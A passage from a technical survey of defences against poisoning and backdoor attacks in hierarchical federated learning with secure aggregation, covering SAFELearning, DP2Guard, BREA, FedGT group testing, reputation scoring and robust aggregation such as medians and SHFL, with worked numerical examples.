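SAFELearning, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses larger groups and reveals only part of each total. In every round, the server arranges the clients in a new random tree, with groups at the lowest level. Clients mask their updates against others in the same group. They also add masks shared with clients in other groups, which cancel only when the server adds the groups' totals together higher up the tree. This second set of masks covers only the low-order bits of each number, so the server can read the high-order bits of each group's total.

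As a decimal example, suppose three groups have totals of 212, 187 and 240 for some parameter, and a fourth group, which contains an attacker, has a total of 6,213. If the server sees only the thousands digits, it receives 0, 0, 0 and 6. These digits identify the unusual group but reveal very little about the other three.

Zhang and colleagues choose how many high-order bits of a group's average to make visible by comparing two upper bounds on how closely a client's update can be guessed. One bound is for guesses from those bits, and the other is for guesses from the full average of all clients. They set the bounds equal and conclude that the group bits reveal no more than the global model does. But actual leakage can differ even when the upper bounds are equal, so the argument supports their choice without guaranteeing privacy.

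The method relies on attackers having to send very large updates. To replace the global model in one round, $A$ attackers among $N$ clients must each multiply the change they want by about

$$\gamma = \frac{N}{\eta A}$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With 1,000 clients, ten attackers and a learning rate of 1, the factor is 100. In preliminary tests, backdoors needed some minimum enlargement even when the attackers spread the work over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers are a small minority, that they do not start at the very beginning of training, and that a trusted party checks identities so that nobody can create unlimited fake clients. The server may be curious about clients' data but does not help the attackers.

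Attackers who knew the groups could defeat the comparison by spreading themselves across all of them and scaling their updates so that every total was equally large. SAFELearning therefore hides the groups from the clients. The server and the clients commit to random numbers before anyone can work out the groups, so neither side can choose them. Each client masks its update with only a few neighbours in its group, and the server alters the public keys it passes on, so two attackers cannot compare the keys they receive to discover that they share a group. If 27 attackers are assigned at random to 27 groups, the chance that every group gets exactly one attacker is less than one in a billion.

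To detect an attack, the server measures how far each group's visible bits are from the current global model and compares the standard deviation of these distances with a threshold based on recent rounds. If the standard deviation exceeds the threshold, the server replaces the most distant group's result with the current global model, which cancels that group's contribution. It repeats this process until the standard deviation no longer exceeds the threshold.

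The test had 1,000 clients in 27 groups of about 37, with mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 images. The backdoors made the model classify certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds. In most scenarios where the attack came near the end of training, either in the last round or over five rounds, SAFELearning detected it every time. It removed nearly all the attackers, flagged no clean groups, and kept the backdoor out of the model without lowering ordinary accuracy.

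The screening did less well against attackers who were present throughout. With five of them, it missed some attackers in the first few rounds, but the model later lost the backdoor as honest training continued. When there were more attackers than groups, the server replaced most groups in each round and training stalled. Many persistent attackers could also plant the backdoor, but the model then failed to learn its main task, which would be a success for an attacker who only wants to stop the training.

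SAFELearning would probably miss an attacker who stays within the spread of honest updates, as in "A Little Is Enough", because such an update barely changes the high-order bits. The method also cannot use a hierarchy's existing groups without losing some protection. A client usually knows which base station it reports to, so an attacker with devices in several districts could place one under each aggregator. An intermediate aggregator would instead have to create hidden groups among its own clients, and would need hundreds of them to form groups of the size Zhang and colleagues tested.

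### Splitting each update between two servers

With a second server, the system can screen clients individually. Each client splits its update into two parts that look random on their own and sends one to each server. Neither server can read the update unless they pool their parts, but they can compute on it together without doing so.

*DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement for industrial devices. The first server subtracts the average of all the parts it holds from each part and sends the results to the second server. The second server does the same with its own parts, then adds the two results for each client. The random masks cancel, which leaves each client's update minus the average update.

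The second server then scores each client on how far its update extends along the main direction in which the updates differ, and on its median cosine similarity to the other clients. K-means divides the clients into two clusters by these scores, and the server flags the smaller cluster as malicious only if the clusters are far enough apart. Without this condition, the server would exclude at least one client in every round. A trust score based on past rounds determines each client's weight, so a client cannot fully restore its influence by behaving well for one round.

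Han and colleagues tested 50 clients with four attacks. In the Fang attack, the malicious clients know the honest updates and the aggregation rule and push the model in the opposite direction. Min-Max and Min-Sum shift the malicious updates while keeping their distances to honest ones within a normal range. The table gives percentage accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 images with 40% of clients malicious.

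| Method | Label flipping | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40.3 | 10.0 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.0 | 24.3 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| FLTrust | 63.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| DP2Guard | 66.4 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

DP2Guard beats FLTrust by a few points and needs no reference dataset. However, some of the figures look odd. Multi-Krum's accuracy is identical under Min-Max and Min-Sum here, and again with 20% and with 30% malicious clients, which would be very unlikely in separate training runs. The tests also did not include backdoors.

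The privacy claim is a more serious problem, because the second server can recover every client's update by itself. Han and colleagues present a proof that neither server learns anything about an update if the two do not collude. Suppose three clients send 5, 8 and 2. Their average is 5, so the second server sees the differences from that average, 0, 3 and −3. It also knows the weights it has assigned, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The system later publishes the weighted average of the real updates, 5.3. The second server computes the same weighted average of the differences, 0.3, and subtracts it from 5.3 to get the missing average of 5. Adding 5 to each difference returns the original updates.

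This subtraction works for any number of clients and parameters because the weights add up to 1. DP2Guard's screening may still be useful, but its second server should be treated as able to read every update. In the privacy test by Han and colleagues, an attacker trying to reconstruct images obtained only noise, but presumably did not do the subtraction.

Like DP2Guard, the earlier two-server scheme LSFL protects clients' updates only while one shared average stays secret. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) describes how each LSFL client adds random noise to its update for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other. To help find outliers, one server sends the other the difference between half of each noisy update and the global average. If one client reveals its noisy update to the receiving server, that server can work out the average and then every client's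 update.

DSFL keeps the two servers but groups clients and assigns them credits based on how far their groups' results deviate. Herath and colleagues report 97.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain averaging fell to 9.39% under a moderate attack. DP2Guard did not exceed 75% on the same dataset even with evenly distributed data, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

In a hierarchy, an intermediate aggregator could be one of the two servers, and another organisation could run the other. If one company ran both, clients would have to trust it not to combine the parts.

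### Revealing distances or votes

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) avoids the second server by having the clients compare the updates. In its protocol, BREA, each client splits its update into secret shares and distributes them among the other clients. The clients use the shares to compute distances between updates, without seeing the updates, and send their results to the server. The server reconstructs the distance between every pair of updates, selects the updates that lie closest together, as in Krum, and receives only the sum of those selected.

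The pairwise distances between updates give the aggregator the information Krum needs, but they also reveal more than a sum would. They determine the shape of the whole set of updates, though not its position or orientation. With 40 clients, 12 of them malicious, BREA converged about as fast as ordinary federated averaging. Its convergence proof assumes IID data.

The work grows with the square of the number of clients, which suits a small edge group better than a national network. For $N$ clients with $A$ attackers, $D$ dropouts, $T$ clients who pool information to spy on others, and $s$ selected updates, the guarantees require

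$$N \ge 2A + 1 + \max(s+2,\; D+2T)$$

In a group of ten clients with two attackers, the aggregator could select three updates and tolerate one dropout and two colluding clients. It would then discard the other seven updates, including at least five honest ones.

Computing on encrypted updates avoids sharing the updates among clients. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites PEAR, which computes similarities between encrypted updates and uses the similarities as weights, and FedGT, which tests overlapping groups to find malicious clients.

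*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) presents a protocol designed for hierarchies. Each client contributes only +1 or −1 for each parameter, indicating whether that parameter should go up or down. The intermediate aggregator learns the majority sign but not the vote counts. The top server combines the groups' results, weighted by group size, without seeing any single group's result.

Voting limits the damage because an attacker cannot make its vote larger, but an attacker can still decide close votes. If seven honest clients split five to two, three attackers can turn the result into a tie. The protocol corrects a limited number of malformed messages, but a vote for the wrong sign is a valid message, so the system counts it. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol protects only the aggregation process against malicious clients.

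Hiding each group's result also stops the top server from comparing the groups to locate an attack. Some protocols hide group totals from the intermediate aggregators as well. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2026) studies networks in which relays pass masked messages from users to a server. In the related work that Joo and colleagues describe, the relays learn nothing about the users' inputs, so they can help compute the sum but have no group total to screen.

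## Tracing a flagged group to a client

A flag on a group total means that at least one client in the group may be malicious, but it could also be a false positive. It does not show which clients are malicious or how many. SHARE excludes a suspicious group without trying to identify the attacker, who can therefore try again in the next round. To exclude the attacker permanently, an aggregator that sees only totals has to compare totals for different combinations of clients.

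### Overlapping groups

Group testing can identify the malicious client in a flagged group. The method was first developed to reduce the number of syphilis tests needed (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). A laboratory tests a mixture of several people's samples and retests each person only if the mixture is positive. Under secure aggregation, however, retesting would require every client in a flagged group to reveal its update. The alternative is to assign clients to overlapping groups in advance, so that the combination of groups that test positive indicates which client is malicious.

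*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing to federated learning. The clients run secure aggregation once in each of several overlapping groups, and the server runs a yes-or-no test on each group's total. An assignment matrix records the groups, with a row for each group, a column for each client, and a 1 where the client is a member. A decoder then uses the matrix and the test results to infer which clients are malicious. FedGT has a single server, but an intermediate aggregator could run it on its own clients.

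Here is a matrix for six clients and four groups:

| Group | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every client is in two groups, and no two clients are in the same pair of groups. Suppose D is malicious and the tests are perfect, so groups 2 and 3 test positive and groups 1 and 4 test negative. The simplest decoder, COMP, clears every member of a negative group and flags everyone else. Group 1's negative result clears A, B and C, and group 4's clears C, E and F, which leaves D. The same method identifies any single attacker with four tests, instead of the six needed to test each client separately.

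Even two attackers can be hard to identify. If A and B are malicious, only group 4 tests negative. That clears C, E and F, so COMP flags A, B and the innocent D. DD, a more cautious decoder, flags a client only if it is the only uncleared member of some positive group. Each positive group here has two, so DD flags no one. *Novel Decoding Algorithm for Noiseless Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2026) describes a third decoder, SCOMP, which starts with the clients DD flags and repeatedly adds the client that appears in the most positive groups that don't yet contain a flagged client. It would flag two of A, B and D, but which two would depend on how it breaks ties.

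More groups reduce the confusion, but the number needed grows quickly. Aldridge and colleagues give a lower bound: for COMP to identify any set of up to $k$ attackers among $n$ clients without error, the number of groups must be at least

$$\min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}(k+1)(k+2),\; n\right\}$$

Identifying four attackers among 15 clients without risk of error takes 15 tests, as many as there are clients. Designs with fewer groups carry some risk of error.

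### When one test is wrong

Suppose again that D is the only attacker, but the test misses the poison in group 3. Only group 2 is positive, and the other three groups together clear all six clients, so COMP flags nobody and leaves the positive result unexplained. If the test instead catches groups 2 and 3 but raises a false alarm on group 1, only C, E and F are cleared, and COMP flags A and B along with D. *Nonadaptive Noise-Resilient Group Testing with Order-Optimal Tests and Fast-and-Reliable Decoding* (2023) notes that COMP and DD both fail when tests are unreliable, because a negative result no longer proves that a group is clean.

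Unlike COMP, FedGT's decoders allow for wrong test results. They calculate how likely each client is to be malicious given all the results, assuming that each test has a 5% chance of being wrong. With the false alarm on group 1 and a prior probability of one in six for each client, A, B and D each have a 60% probability of being malicious, and the others each have 4%. With the missed detection in group 3, A, D and E each have only a 13% probability, because the most likely explanation is that nobody is malicious and group 2 was a false alarm. The decoders still cannot separate clients when the results fit them equally well.

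FedGT has two rules for deciding which clients to flag from these probabilities. One flags every client whose probability is above a threshold, which the operators calculate in advance to balance missed detections against false alarms. The other estimates the number of attackers from the number of negative groups, then flags that many clients, choosing those with the highest probabilities. With one negative group in four, the best estimate is two attackers, so in the false-alarm case this rule would flag two of A, B and D, at least one of which is innocent.

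### When every group tests positive

If A and F are malicious, they contaminate all four groups. No client then belongs to a clean group, so COMP flags all six. In this design, three of the 15 possible pairs of attackers have this effect, as do 16 of the 20 possible trios. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose matrices so that, for the number of attackers they want to withstand, randomly placed attackers have at most a 20% chance of contaminating every group. The small matrix meets that limit for two attackers but not for three.

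However, the group test in the FedGT experiments cannot flag every group. The server evaluates each group's model on 100 validation images, then clusters the groups by this result and by the main direction in which their final layers differ. It passes the best-performing cluster and flags the rest. If every group is contaminated, the test still passes the least damaged groups, including the attackers in them. FedGT therefore needs at least one clean group, whichever test it uses.

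### What the overlapping totals reveal

Like SHARE's regrouping, overlap lets the aggregator add and subtract totals. In the small matrix, adding the totals of groups 1 and 2 and subtracting those of groups 3 and 4 gives

$$(A+B+C)+(A+D+E)-(B+D+F)-(C+E+F) = 2A-2F$$

where each letter stands for that client's update. The aggregator learns the exact difference between A's update and F's, even though every total covered three clients. If it knew one of the two updates, it could work out the other.

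Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT protects clients as well as secure aggregation over $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the totals that does not cancel completely. With $M$ as the assignment matrix and $b$ as a list of multipliers, one for each group,

$$r = \min_{b:\, bM \neq 0} \lVert bM \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. The multipliers (1, 1, −1, −1) leave two clients, and no choice leaves only one, so $r$ is 2 for the small matrix.

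This count ignores the size of the multipliers. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) points out that a combination of two clients' models nearly exposes one of them if its multiplier is much larger than the other's. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which clients may appear in a combination only in sets of at least $T$ that share one multiplier. The small matrix fails this standard even for $T=2$, because A and F have different multipliers.

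### FedGT's results with 15 clients

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, with $r=4$. The server ran the group test only once, in round five of 30 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and excluded the flagged clients from then on. The test round needs about twice as much communication as an ordinary one, since eight groups of four make 32 uploads instead of 15.

The malicious clients labelled their pictures of horses as deer. The table gives the percentage of test-set horses that the final model classified as deer. RFA is a defence that also works with secure aggregation. It approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and does not identify attackers.

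| Malicious clients | No defence | RFA | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, threshold | All attackers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 16.9 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The threshold rule nearly eliminated the attack but excluded more honest clients than the other rule. With five attackers, overall accuracy was 76.5% under the threshold rule, compared with 78.1% with no defence and 80.5% with exactly the attackers removed. The other rule did well with up to three attackers but flagged too few when there were more, since the number of attackers is hard to estimate when most groups are contaminated.

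The journal version by Xhemrishi and colleagues (2025) reports the mean of missed detections and false alarms, each as a share of all clients. On CIFAR-10 this was 8.78% for the estimated-number rule and 13.80% for the threshold rule. The total share of misclassified clients is twice the mean, or about 2.6 and 4.1 clients out of 15. An aggregator that flagged nobody would do about as well as the estimated-number rule, because it would misclassify only the attackers, who averaged 2.5 per run, or 3 excluding runs without an attack.

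FedGT still protected the model because excluding a few honest clients does little harm when all clients have similar data, while one missed attacker can do real damage. But an operator who wants to accuse an institution needs better evidence than FedGT provides.

The errors come partly from the group test, which misclassified 9.16% of groups. If these misclassifications were independent, all eight results would be right less than half the time. Even with perfect tests, no decoder could always identify three attackers among 15 clients, because there are 455 possible sets of three and eight yes-or-no results have only 256 possible patterns.

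The harm from false alarms was clearer on ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs that Xhemrishi and colleagues divided unevenly among 15 clients. The attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. With five attackers, the undefended model made this mistake on 38.7% of melanomas, and a model trained with only the attackers removed made it on 20.0%. The threshold rule reduced this to 17.7%, because it also excluded honest clients whose unusual data biased the model towards the same mistake. But the resulting model's average accuracy over all the classes was 54.9%, compared with 60.3% for the undefended model. The rule misclassified about six of the 15 clients on average.

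Identifying attackers was less useful when they shifted all their labels by one class. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.1% without a defence, 71.7% and 76.8% with FedGT's two rules, and 78.5% with RFA. But RFA uses three times the communication of ordinary secure aggregation in every round, while FedGT adds overhead only when it tests.

### Where FedGT stops working

Xhemrishi and colleagues designed FedGT for collaborations between fewer than 50 institutions, such as banks or hospitals. In a test with 30 clients in 12 groups of six, including six attackers, the threshold rule nearly removed the attack. But the decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. It tracks up to 256 patterns with eight groups and 4,096 with 12, so a network of thousands of phones would need an approximate decoder.

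FedGT is also limited to attackers who poison their data before training and otherwise follow the protocol. This limit matters because FedGT assumes that each client sends the same update to every group. The matrix may be public, and malicious clients that control their updates could use it to frame an honest client. Suppose that B poisons only group 1 and D poisons only group 2. Groups 3 and 4 test negative, which clears everyone except A, so COMP flags A, the only client in both poisoned groups. To prevent this, the protocol would have to force each client to send the same update to every group. An attacker could also behave honestly in the single test round and start poisoning afterwards.

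### Scoring clients over many rounds

Each client in a hierarchy normally reports to one intermediate aggregator, so the groups do not overlap. *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, Justin Gouge's 2025 master's thesis at York University in Toronto, creates overlap over time by randomly reassigning clients to new groups, or cohorts, in every round. The top server tests the average from each cohort's edge server.

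The test uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Gouge trains it on cohort averages from a run without attackers, so it should reconstruct poisoned averages worse than honest ones. The top server flags every cohort whose loss, mostly reconstruction error, is above the average for that round. Because some cohort will nearly always be above average, the server flags cohorts only when the losses are more spread out than in clean training.

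Each client starts with a score of 0. Membership of a flagged cohort adds 1, membership of an unflagged one subtracts 1, and the system removes the client when its score reaches a threshold. Gouge sets the threshold $t$ from the share $p$ of cohorts that contain an attacker and the accepted risk $q$ of removing an honest client:

$$t = \left\lceil \frac{\ln q}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and cohorts of two, the attackers can contaminate at most 30 of the 50 cohorts, so $p=0.6$. For a risk of 1%, the formula gives 9.02, which rounds up to 10.

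This is cautious for pairs, because an honest client's partner is malicious in only 30 of 99 cases. It fails for cohorts of four, because 30 attackers could contaminate all 25 cohorts, which would make $p$ equal to 1 and leave the threshold undefined. The next table shows what would happen with random cohorts, a perfect test and a threshold of 10.

| Clients per cohort | Honest client shares a cohort with an attacker in one round | The same in ten rounds running |
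|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 67% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 84% | 18% |

With a perfect test, every attacker reaches a score of 10 in the tenth round, but in cohorts of six, almost a fifth of the honest clients would too. Missed detections make this worse by lowering attackers' scores, which delays their removal while the average honest client's score keeps rising in cohorts of four or six. Missed detections are also likely in large cohorts, because about 89% of cohorts of six contain an attacker, and those cohorts are unlikely all to have an above-average loss.

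Gouge's alternative method uses Bayes' rule to compare the probability that a client is malicious with the probability that it is honest. It requires the share of attackers and the autoencoder's past error rates. The method treats any flag on an honest client's cohort as an autoencoder error, but the flag may be correct because another member is malicious. If the autoencoder had never raised a false alarm, a single flag would reduce the client's calculated probability of being honest to zero.

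A corrected version could work faster than the scores. If each cohort has two clients and the test is perfect, an attacker's cohort is flagged in every round and an honest client's in 30% of rounds, so each flag multiplies the odds that a client is an attacker by 3.3. Four flags in a row raise those odds from 30:70 to about 51:1. A single round without a flag proves that the client is honest.

In the experiments, 30 of 100 clients attacked a model that recognizes handwritten digits by reversing the signs of their updates or adding noise. Cohorts had two, four or six clients, or a random number from two to six. Both methods brought accuracy close to the level without attackers and did better than dropping flagged cohorts for one round without keeping scores. The Bayesian method removed more attackers in many cases, despite its faulty formula. Gouge acknowledges that removal sometimes took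 a long time. The tests used only one easy dataset and the attacks were crude, so the results don't show that the autoencoder could detect an attacker whose updates stay within the range of honest ones.

### The privacy cost of changing groups

Like SHARE's regrouping, reassigning clients between rounds lets a curious server subtract totals, although the results are only approximate while the models keep changing. Güler and colleagues warn that these changes become small near the end of training, which makes the results more accurate. In the worst case, where the models do not change at all, random selection exposes every client's model after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of clients.

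Multi-RoundSecAgg protects individual clients by selecting them in fixed batches, so that the server can at best recover the sum of $T$ clients' models. But clients who always take part together also receive identical scores, so the operators can trace an attack only as far as the batch.

### What defeats a score

Tracing is impossible when groups are fixed. If the clients around a base station always form one group, they all have the same score, and further rounds add no information about which of them is malicious. *SMTFL* (2025), which also gives all members of a group the same score, separates the members of a suspicious group in later rounds. In a hierarchy, an aggregator with enough clients can do this by dividing them into several masked groups.

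Intermittent attackers can keep their scores low. *FLARE* (2025) warns that a test that ignores past rounds misses clients that behave well for several rounds before attacking, but a simple running score can miss them too. Under Gouge's rule, a lone attacker who poisons every other round gains a point and then loses it, so the score never gets near 10. The rule also has no lower limit on scores, so an attacker who is honest for 20 rounds can reach −20 and then poison 29 rounds in a row without being removed. *Fast, Private, and Protected* caps reputation at its starting value of 1, so clients can't build up credit before attacking.

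A reputation score is also only as reliable as the test used to compute it. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), honest clients ended with reputations about 0.68 above those of malicious clients under Multi-Krum, and the malicious clients' reputations were close to zero. Under another defence, AutoDFL, stealthy backdoor attackers kept reputations of up to 0.85 when the data were non-IID.

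A client can erase its record by changing its identity. If it returns under a new name after its removal, it starts again at 0 and can poison at least nine more rounds under Gouge's rule. A new identity helps an attacker even more where newcomers start with full trust, as in *Fast, Private, and Protected*. Hospitals bound by a contract can hardly change their names, but phone owners can create new accounts unless the operators check identities. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) describes a partial remedy, FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar to one another. This can weaken an attacker with many accounts, but it requires access to each client's separate update.

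### What to do with a suspect

Gouge's system replaces a flagged client with a new one, while FedGT excludes flagged clients for the rest of training. Permanent removal is hard to justify based on group totals, particularly when attackers are rare and most flagged clients may be honest.

A milder response is to reduce the suspect's influence. Under secure aggregation, the aggregator can do this by selecting the client less often, but it cannot lower the client's weight itself, because each client applies its weight before masking. *Fast, Private, and Protected* multiplies the reputation of every client in a bad round by a number below 1, and of every client in a good round by a number slightly above 1. With factors of 0.5 and 1.1, an honest client caught in one bad round would need eight good rounds to recover fully, while an attacker who poisons every round would never recover.

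Temporarily suspending a suspected client limits further damage and tests the accusation. If groups keep failing during the suspension, someone else is probably poisoning them. If the failures stop, the case against the client is stronger, though an attacker trying to frame it could have stopped on purpose.

For hospitals and banks, the next step would be a human review. Xhemrishi and colleagues include faulty hardware and accidental mislabelling among the causes of a "malicious" client, and an institution can check for both. It could also agree to send its update unmasked so that the aggregator can test it alone, like the individual retest in medicine. This exposes only one client's update instead of a whole group's.

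The system also needs a way to readmit clients it excluded by mistake, such as the Pardon module of Ding et al. A client with rare but correct data may fail an automatic test every time, so its readmission should depend on the review rather than on another run of that test.

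## Combining the surviving updates and passing them up

After handling the updates it suspects are malicious, an aggregator must combine the rest into a form the top server can use. Screening makes mistakes, so some of the remaining updates may be malicious and some honest ones will be missing. The combining rule determines how much harm these mistakes do.

### Averaging what is left

Aggregators usually take a plain average of the surviving updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* averages the updates that pass its filter, and can also give similar updates more weight so that borderline or misclassified ones count for less. Aggregators can instead apply a robust aggregation rule to the surviving updates as a second defence.

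The ten clients used earlier to compare screening rules illustrate the trade-off. The honest clients' updates averaged (2.5, 2.5). A cosine threshold of 0 removed client I, which had sent (−21, −21), but kept the other nine, including the second attacker, J. The table shows the result of three combining rules when the filter removes client I and when it lets client I through.

| Combining rule | Filter removes I | Filter misses I |
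|---|---|---|
| Average | (2.33, 2.33) | (0, 0) |
| Clipping at length 5, then average | (2.35, 2.21) | (1.76, 1.64) |
| Median | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2) |

The median is three times as far from the honest average as the plain average is when the filter works, but it is hardly affected when the filter fails, whereas the plain average becomes useless. Clipping adds almost no error when the filter works and prevents the worst errors when it fails, so it is a sensible default if the filter is fairly reliable but not completely so.

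Weighting updates by similarity is less obviously useful. Using the cosine similarities from the same example as weights, the weighted average of the nine surviving updates is (2.53, 2.12). This weighting nearly halves the influence of H, the honest client with unusual data, but barely changes J's influence, because J's update points in the usual direction.

### Reported data sizes

A client that exaggerates its number of examples does more harm in a hierarchy because it raises its whole group's weight as well as its own weight within the group.

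Suppose ten aggregators each serve ten clients with 100 examples apiece, so every client has 1% of the total weight. If one client claims 900 examples, it gets half the weight (900/1,800) in its group's average, and the group gets 1,800/10,800 of the weight in the global average, so the client's overall weight rises to 8.3%.

If the aggregator caps claims at 200 and passes the capped total up, the client's weight falls to 200/10,100, or 2%. If it applies the cap to its own average but forwards the claimed total, the client has a weight of 3% and every other client in the group gets more than its share. Equal weights remove the incentive to lie, but a hospital with 10,000 records then counts the same as a clinic with 100.

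Screening creates a second problem with the counts. At both levels, the formulas in Gouge for multi-layer systems use the total number of examples for all clients attached to an edge server, which works as long as every client's update goes into the average. Suppose two clients with 100 and 300 examples send the values 4 and 8, and the aggregator drops a third client with 600. The survivors' weighted average is 7. Dividing their weighted sum by the old total of 1,000 gives 2.8, which pulls the parameter towards zero if the clients sent whole models. Dividing by 400 but reporting 1,000 to the top server gives the right average two and a half times the proper weight.

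The aggregator should therefore use the survivors' total in both places. This reduces a region's influence when false alarms remove its honest clients, which is a real drawback. But if the aggregator reported the full total, an attacker whose update it had dropped could still raise its group's weight by claiming a huge dataset, which would benefit any accomplice whose update survived. If the aggregator drops every update, it should report a count of zero, because sending the old model with the usual count would slow the global model's progress.

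### A median at each level

A weighted average of weighted averages is the overall average, but medians do not combine this way. Take nine clients whose values for some parameter are the numbers from 1 to 9:

| Aggregator | Values | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |

The median of the three medians is 4, while the median of all nine values is 5. This discrepancy is usually tolerable when clients are honest, but when some are malicious, taking medians in stages also changes how many attackers the system can withstand, and that number depends on where in the hierarchy they are.

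Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four attackers send 100. The median of all nine values is 5, an honest value. Now suppose the nine clients are split evenly among three aggregators, and each aggregator and the top server take the median of their inputs. If two of the aggregators have two attackers each, both pass up 100, and the top server's result is also 100. Random placement produces this arrangement 21% of the time. Adding a level makes the tree more vulnerable. With 27 clients and three inputs at every node, eight well-placed attackers control the result, compared with 14 for a single median over all the clients.

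Concentrating the attackers has the opposite effect. Suppose five of the nine clients are malicious, with three under one aggregator and one under each of the others. Only one aggregator reports 100, so the top server returns an honest value, although a single median over all nine clients would have returned 100. A hierarchy of medians is therefore a good defence against an attacker who controls one building or district, but a poor one against an attacker who can spread devices across aggregators.

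Another difficulty is that the server at the top of a tree may receive very few inputs. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) works with four clients, and the top server in the four-region trees that Alqattan studied also received four inputs. With four values, the median is the average of the middle two, which is the same as the trimmed mean when the highest and lowest values are removed.

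With four inputs, Krum can still be calculated for one attacker, but its guarantee requires at least five. Each score then covers only the nearest neighbour, so two attackers who send identical updates both score zero, and Krum selects their update. The aircraft-engine paper tested two coordinated attackers among four clients and describes this as a stress test outside Krum's guarantee. A top server with four regional results can tolerate one bad region if it takes the median, but two bad regions that agree will shift the result under any rule.

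A median also ignores the counts, so a group of two clients weighs as much as a group of twenty.

### SHFL: trusting what stays close to the global model

Tavallaie and colleagues designed SHFL for both levels at once. Each intermediate aggregator ranks its clients by the distance between their models and the global model:

$$t_i = \lVert M_i - M_{\text{global}} \rVert_2$$

The aggregator drops the $a$ clients with the largest distances, where $a$ is the estimated number of attackers in the group. It then randomly picks a few of the remaining clients and averages their models, weighted by data size. In the paper's example, an aggregator has ten clients and an estimate of up to three attackers, so it drops the three farthest clients and picks three of the other seven.

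SHFL chooses randomly among the surviving clients for fairness. Multi-Krum always prefers the updates nearest to the majority, so when only a minority of clients take part in each round, it tends to pick the same typical clients every time. In SHFL, every client that survives the cut has the same chance of being picked. The cut is no fairer than before, because a client with unusual data may be among the farthest, and so be removed, in every round.

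If a client starts training from the global model, $t_i$ is the length of its update. SHFL's filter at the edge therefore ignores direction, and a client that reversed the sign of its honest update would keep the same rank. In the group of ten, allowing for three attackers removes I, H and G, of which one is an attacker and two are honest. J, the other attacker, sent the shortest update, so it ranks as the most trustworthy client in the group. It has a 43% chance of being among the three clients whose updates the aggregator averages.

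The aggregator ranks the clients and chooses some before asking them to train, and the list of settings suggests that it renewed the choice every three rounds. This leaves another gap, because a client could send an honest model for the ranking and a poisoned one afterwards.

### How SHFL weights the groups

Tavallaie and colleagues expect some attackers to get past the edge, so the top server also judges each group's model by its distance $b_i$ from the global model. It combines this with the amount of data $D_i$ behind the model:

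$$x_i = \frac{D_i}{\min_j D_j} \times \frac{\max_j b_j}{b_i}$$

More data or a shorter distance gives a higher $x_i$. The server then chooses weights $w_i$ to maximise $\sum_i x_i \log(w_i + 1)$, where each weight must be at least $\zeta$ and their sum at most $\tau$. Each group's share of the global model is its weight divided by $\tau$.

The paper's solution fills several lines, but it reduces to something short. At the maximum, a little extra weight must be worth the same wherever it goes, so $x_i/(w_i+1)$ has the same value for every group above the floor. That makes $w_i+1$ proportional to $x_i$. Since the $n$ values of $w_i+1$ add up to $\tau+n$,

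$$w_i = \frac{x_i(\tau+n)}{\sum_j x_j} - 1$$

If this falls below $\zeta$ for some group, the server gives that group $\zeta$ and uses the same formula to divide the rest among the other groups.

Tavallaie and colleagues used ten groups with equal data, $\tau=10$ and $\zeta=0.1$ against their strongest attack. With these settings, every group has a weight of 1 if all the distances are equal. If one group's model is twice as far from the global model as the others, its $x$ is 1 and theirs is 2, so the formula gives it a weight of 20/19 − 1, or about 0.05. The server raises this to 0.1 and divides the remaining 9.9 equally among the other nine groups, which get 1.1 each. The table shows the weights for other distances.

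| Distance of one group, with the others at 1 | Its weight | Weight of each other group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

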